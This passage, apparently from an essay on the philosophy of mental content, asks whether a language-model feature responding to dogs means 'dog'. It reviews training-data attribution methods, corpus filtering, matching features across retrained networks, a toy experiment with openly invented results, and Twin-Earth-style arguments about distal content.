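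An average over training runs can also hide a text's effect. Suppose that "X" responds to the vet's note with strength 0.5 in every run when the text is in the corpus, and that when the text is removed, the strength is 1 in half the runs and 0 in the other half. The average is the same, but half the networks no longer respond to the note. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) propose predicting the whole distribution of results, and find training examples that change it drastically without necessarily changing the average.

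### The effect of removing one text

Retraining a network once for every text in a corpus takes too much compute, so researchers look for ways to predict the results. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought one such method, influence functions, into machine learning from the statistics of the 1970s and 1980s.

Let z₁, …, zₙ be the training texts, and let the loss L(z, θ) measure how badly a network with weights θ predicts the text z. The goal of training is to find the weights θ̂ that minimize the average loss R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ). Let θ_ε be the weights that minimize R(θ) + εL(z, θ), which gives one training text z a little extra emphasis ε. Setting ε = −1/n removes z, since z counts for 1/n of the average.

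At a minimum the slope is zero, so

∇R(θ_ε) + ε∇L(z, θ_ε) = 0.

Write Δ for the change in the weights, θ_ε − θ̂. If ε is small, Δ is small too, and one can approximate both slopes from their values at θ̂:

∇R(θ̂) + HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0.

H is the Hessian, a matrix that records how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The approximation drops terms that multiply ε by Δ or Δ by itself, which are much smaller than the rest. The slope ∇R(θ̂) is zero because θ̂ is the original minimum. Solving for Δ gives Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂), and with ε = −1/n the effect of removing z is

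Δ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

A measurement φ then changes by about (1/n) ∇φ(θ̂)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂). A text therefore has a large effect on "X" if its loss gradient is large, if moving the weights in that direction raises the loss on the other texts only slightly, and if "X" is sensitive to the resulting shift.

The approximation's error grows with the share of the data removed, as a model with a single weight shows. Let the training examples be the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, with loss ½(θ − z)². The best weight is their average, 6, and H is 1. The formula gives a change in the weight of (6 − 10)/5 = −0.8 when the 10 is removed. The true change is −1, since the other four numbers average 5. If the 8 is removed too, the predictions for the two removals add up to −1.2, but the true change is −2. The error is negligible for one text in a million, but dog-text is a much larger share of what people write.

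Koh and Liang found a close match between predicted and actual changes for a simple classifier of handwritten digits, whose loss has a single minimum. For an image network with 2,616 weights, which does not meet that assumption, the correlation was 0.86. They measured the actual changes in that network by training the finished network further rather than retraining from scratch. They noted that the method relies on the model changing little, and left open how to handle the removal of a whole subpopulation.

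Later work found much poorer agreement with retraining in neural networks. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) traced most of the disagreement to three differences between the formula and retraining from scratch. The formula describes a small change to a network that has already been trained. Researchers add a term to make H invertible, which keeps the new weights near the old ones. They also usually stop training before it reaches a minimum, so retraining also shows the effect of further training. Bae and colleagues concluded that the estimates often accurately answer a different question, namely how the network would change if it lost one example while keeping its predictions close to what they were. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted this reinterpretation for large language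 models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, still reports that the original formula performs poorly in practice.

The reinterpretation matters for a theory of content. For an account based on learning, the relevant question is whether "X" would have formed without certain texts. The estimate instead describes how an existing "X" would shift if the network forgot them a little, which is closer to editing the trained network than to training it on different texts.

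### Predictions from many retrained networks

Another approach is to retrain on many random parts of the corpus and fit a formula to the results. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, did this for image classifiers. They drew random subsets of the training images, trained a network on each, and recorded how it did on a chosen test image. They then fitted the equation

g(S) = c₀ + c₁s₁ + … + cₙsₙ,

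where sⱼ is 1 if the subset S contains image j and 0 otherwise, and cⱼ is the estimated effect of that image. A penalty on large coefficients pushes most of them to zero.

Researchers trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10's 50,000 small training images, then fitted equations to the results. The equations predicted the average results for new random halves with a correlation above 0.99. They also predicted the effects of deliberately removing images. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 selected training images could turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Each network took only 17 seconds to train, but for a large language model, a single retraining run is a major expense.

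Training networks on random halves of a corpus also gives poor evidence about what would happen without any texts about dogs. Even if the corpus contained only 20 such texts, a random half would leave out all of them about once in a million draws. Almost every network in the sample would have been trained on some of them, so the fitted equation would have to extrapolate to a corpus with none. A researcher could instead divide the corpus by subject and include or exclude whole subjects at random.

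Researchers usually score a prediction method by how well it ranks the results of retraining on different subsets. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) compares how much those results vary between random seeds with how much they vary between subsets. If λ is the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets, even a perfect prediction will have a correlation of only 1/√(1 + λ) with the results of one retraining run per subset. λ was 3.43 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on Wikipedia text, so the highest possible correlations are about 0.48 and 0.85. Averaging five runs per subset raises these limits to about 0.77 and 0.96. A low score may therefore reflect noise in the retraining as much as errors in the method.

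Ilyas and Engstrom's 2025 method fixes the seed and calculates the exact first-order effect of changing the training data by working backwards through every step of the training run. When they removed a random 1% of the data, the method's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the true results on CIFAR-10, where the best earlier methods reached 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a Google language model with about two billion weights, the correlation was 0.97. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20%, as expected of a first-order estimate. The method also requires a training procedure in which small changes to the data have steady effects, so many standard procedures need adjusting first.

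Each measurement takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduced the computation needed for many measurements by calculating well-chosen combinations of them, and tested this on a language model with 92 million weights. Most of these language experiments are also narrower than they sound. Ilyas and Engstrom varied only the data for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished network to some use. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) likewise began its retraining runs from GPT-2's finished weights. A feature for dogs would normally have formed before fine-tuning, so varying the fine-tuning data cannot show what the network would have been like without that feature.

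### Removing a whole subject

Removing one note about a dog probably changes "X" very little, because thousands of similar notes remain. This is true of every such note, so the sum of their individual effects may be tiny even if "X" would never have formed with all of them missing. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that this kind of redundancy lowers the performance of methods that score training texts. To measure the effect of dog-text as a whole, a researcher therefore has to remove all of it together.

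*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) describes the effects of such a removal in the most detail. The networks still read the whole corpus, but training no longer corrected their predictions wherever a chosen skill was involved. In one experiment, networks learned chess from records of games, and training ignored their predictions whenever a player was in check. A network with 64 million weights then gave about half its probability to moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a fully trained one. Its preferred legal reply still matched the move played in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for the fully trained network and 30% by chance. Networks trained only on games without any check ranked the legal replies about as well.

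The rest of the corpus had therefore taught the networks much of the skill. When training on the missing predictions resumed, chess networks needed at most 0.10% to 0.78% of the text tokens that a new network would need to reach the same level, or 3.1% to 7.5% counting the steps that restart training. Similarly, a network trained without dog-text might still learn from stories of wolves, cats and pets, and then need only a few texts about dogs to develop a feature like "X". In that case, "without dog-text, no 'X'" would be true, but we could infer little from it about how much of "X" came from dog-text.

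Evaluating such a counterfactual does not always require retraining a large network. Marosi and Antal used experiments on language models with 60 million to 1 billion weights to predict how withholding six skills would affect models with 7 billion. They expressed the delay in each skill as a difference in general prediction error, measured in nats, and their predictions were off by 0.058 nats on average. Checking these predictions still required training the 7-billion-weight models.

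Studies of grammar have found a similar effect. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) looked at phrases such as "a beautiful five days", which make up about 0.02% of the utterances in its corpus. Models trained without any of the detected instances could still tell well-formed examples from scrambled ones. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) gradually widened its deletions, from 2,312 sentences with expressions such as "let alone" and "much less" to about 180,000 sentences with either "let" or "alone". One could do the same for dogs by first deleting sentences with the word "dog", then those with breed names, then those that mention barking or kennels.

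Removing a subject from a training corpus is harder than removing a phrase. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) estimated that its filter for certain grammatical patterns missed about 30 sentences in 1.5 million. The filter in *DETER* caught 99% of medical documents, but only 45% of the documents it removed were medical. At the setting that best balanced the two kinds of error, it left 15% of the medical documents in the corpus.

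A filter that caught nearly all dog-text would probably also remove stories about foxes, wolves and hunting, and any change in "X" might be due to their loss. But a filter that spared those stories would leave some dog-text from which the network could still learn. One way to limit the loss of related text is to remove short passages instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tried this on medical text while aiming to preserve knowledge of biology.

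The side effects can at least be measured. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) trained models with 254 million weights on Wikipedia, removing either biology alone or biology and three related subjects, including medicine and chemistry. Relearning biology took 325 training steps after the narrow deletion and 350 after the wide one. Removing the related subjects therefore made little difference in that case, but the result may not carry over to dogs and foxes, which share more of their vocabulary.

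### Finding "X" in another network

Even after a perfect deletion, we must still decide which feature of the new network to compare with "X". An edited copy keeps the same units in the same places, so "X" remains the same direction. But a network trained with a different seed arranges its units differently, and a direction in one network has no automatic counterpart in another.

The difficulty arises even within a single network. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that autoencoders trained on the activations of Llama 3 8B, differing only in their seeds, shared only 30% of their roughly 131,000 features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found that the proportion of features with a match fell from 91.8% to 54.5% as the number of features rose from 512 to 32,768. A feature narrow enough to distinguish dogs from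 foxes is more likely to come from a large set, where matches are less reliable.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* argues that features without a match in other runs often belong to small groups that together describe the same part of the activations in every run, though each run divides that part differently. A researcher could then compare groups instead of individual features. But if the group that contains "X" also covers wolves and foxes, the comparison will not show whether the content of "X" is dog.

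Separately trained networks resemble each other in some ways. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found very similar large-scale structure in models trained from four seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that predictions converge more reliably across seeds for frequent words and grammatical words than for rarer words and content words. "Dog" is a content word, so it belongs to the less reliable group.

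A researcher could avoid comparing directions by matching features according to the texts that activate them, but the choice of texts then matters. If "X" in the new network is defined as whichever feature responds most to dogs, no retraining can show that "X" would have responded to something else. This raises Baker's question about how to specify a symbol again, in a harder form than in Block's example. If trees caused the word "cow", we could still identify the word by its spelling, but a feature in a retrained network has nothing like a spelling.

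Some recent work connects individual features with training data within the original network. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses influence functions to trace parts of a network, including single features, back to training texts, then changes the training data to check the results. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) first fits a simple rule to a network's features, then traces the rule to particular training examples. These methods may identify the texts that shaped "X", but determining what "X" would have responded to after very different training still requires a way to match features across networks.

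### A toy experiment

A small experiment makes the difficulties easier to see. Suppose a researcher writes a corpus of simple stories and labels each one by the animals in it, so she does not need a filter to find the dog-text and fox-text. She makes four versions of the corpus, one with both kinds of text, one with only dog-text, one with only fox-text, and one with neither. She replaces the removed stories with stories about boats so that all four versions have the same length. She trains five networks with different seeds on each version. *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (2024) also used five seeds for each of its altered corpora of 100 million words.

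In each network, she picks the feature whose responses to a fixed set of stories about other animals best match those of "X" in a reference network trained on the full corpus. She then measures its average response to new stories about dogs and foxes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows invented but possible results.

| Training text | Response to dog-text | Response to fox-text |
|---|---|---|
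| Dog-text and fox-text | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Dog-text only | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Fox-text only | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If responses have a standard deviation of 0.2 across seeds, the average of five networks has a standard error of about 0.09, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.13. A gap of 0.4 would then be convincing, but a gap of 0.1 would not.

In the table, removing fox-text from training raises the response of "X" to foxes from 0.2 to 0.6, because a network that has never read about foxes has not learned to tell them from dogs. To break the law connecting fox-text with "X", the researcher would have to add stories that contrast the two animals. Training without a kind of text is therefore different from supposing that this kind of text cannot activate "X". The point applies to Dretske as well as Fodor, since a pupil whose lessons include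 no foxes may still confuse them with dogs.

Without dog-text in the corpus, the closest match to "X" may be a feature for foxes, which responds to fox-text with strength 0.8. Foxes would then still activate the matched feature. The researcher could refuse to call this feature "X" because it responds so weakly to dogs, and report that without dog-text "X" disappears and foxes can no longer activate it. But this apparent dependence on dogs would come from her decision to count only a feature for dogs as "X".

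The results also show why adding separate effects can fail. The original response to foxes is 0.2. Removing dog-text raises it by 0.6 and removing fox-text raises it by 0.4, so adding the effects predicts 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.2 when both are missing. The actual figure is 0.1, and 1.2 isn't possible on this scale. Influence estimates and the equations fitted to random subsets both add effects in this way. They can be accurate for small or random deletions but badly wrong about removing two related subjects.

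### The same text from a different source

Suppose that researchers overcame all these problems and could predict exactly which network would result from any corpus and seed. They still could not use this ability to decide whether "X" means dog or something about text. Training takes a corpus D and a seed s and returns the weights

θ = A(D, s).

Dogs do not appear in this formula, so they affect the weights only by affecting D. In a world without dogs, generations of novelists could have invented the animal and written about it in exactly the words of the actual corpus. Training with the same seed would produce the same weights in both worlds, and training with random seeds would produce the same networks with the same probabilities.

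Every experiment on the networks would therefore have the same result in both worlds. "X" would respond to the same inputs, the same edits would silence it, and retraining without the same texts would have the same effects. So no such experiment can show that "X" depends on dogs as opposed to the text. Finding that out requires studying the people who wrote the text.

This does not show that "X" lacks distal content. A similar argument applies to people, since a brain that received identical stimulation from birth would presumably develop in the same way whatever caused it. The woman on Earth and her counterpart on Twin Earth could be alike inside, apart from the water in their bodies, and still think about different liquids. Anyone who accepts this holds that content depends partly on a thinker's surroundings, and can say that "X" means dog in our world and an imaginary animal in the novelists'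 world. The argument refutes only the view that the network and its training text alone determine the content.

The novelists' world is also very remote. If there had been no dogs, people would almost certainly not have written the same corpus by coincidence. Independent witnesses agree about dogs in many details because there are dogs to observe. Without dogs, then, there would plausibly have been no dog-text and no "X", so "X" does depend on dogs for its existence. But dogs affect "X" only through text. "X" would also have been missing if dogs had existed and nobody had written about them, and the same text would have produced "X" whatever its source. The training history thus has the same pattern that made the retinal image a better candidate than the dog.

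Accounts on which training selects features for a purpose have trouble assigning distal content to a network trained only to predict text. A purpose can concern something at the far end of a causal chain, as it may in natural selection. A frog that snaps at flies gets fed, and one that snaps at black pellets does not, so flies affect the frog's survival by a route that does not pass through its eyes. Selection therefore depends partly on the flies themselves, though Fodor doubted that this settles what the frog represents. Dogs have no comparable effect on the network's training. Its loss compares its predictions with the next piece of text, and the loss is the same whether a real dog prompted that text or a novelist made it up.

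A defender of such an account can reply that dogs explain why the text has the regularities that made "X" useful for prediction. This is true in our world but not in the novelists' world, so it distinguishes them. But in both worlds, training kept "X" because it was useful for predicting text, and the defender needs a reason to trace the explanation past the text to the dog. Dretske faced the same choice between the doorbell's ringing and the button press that caused it.
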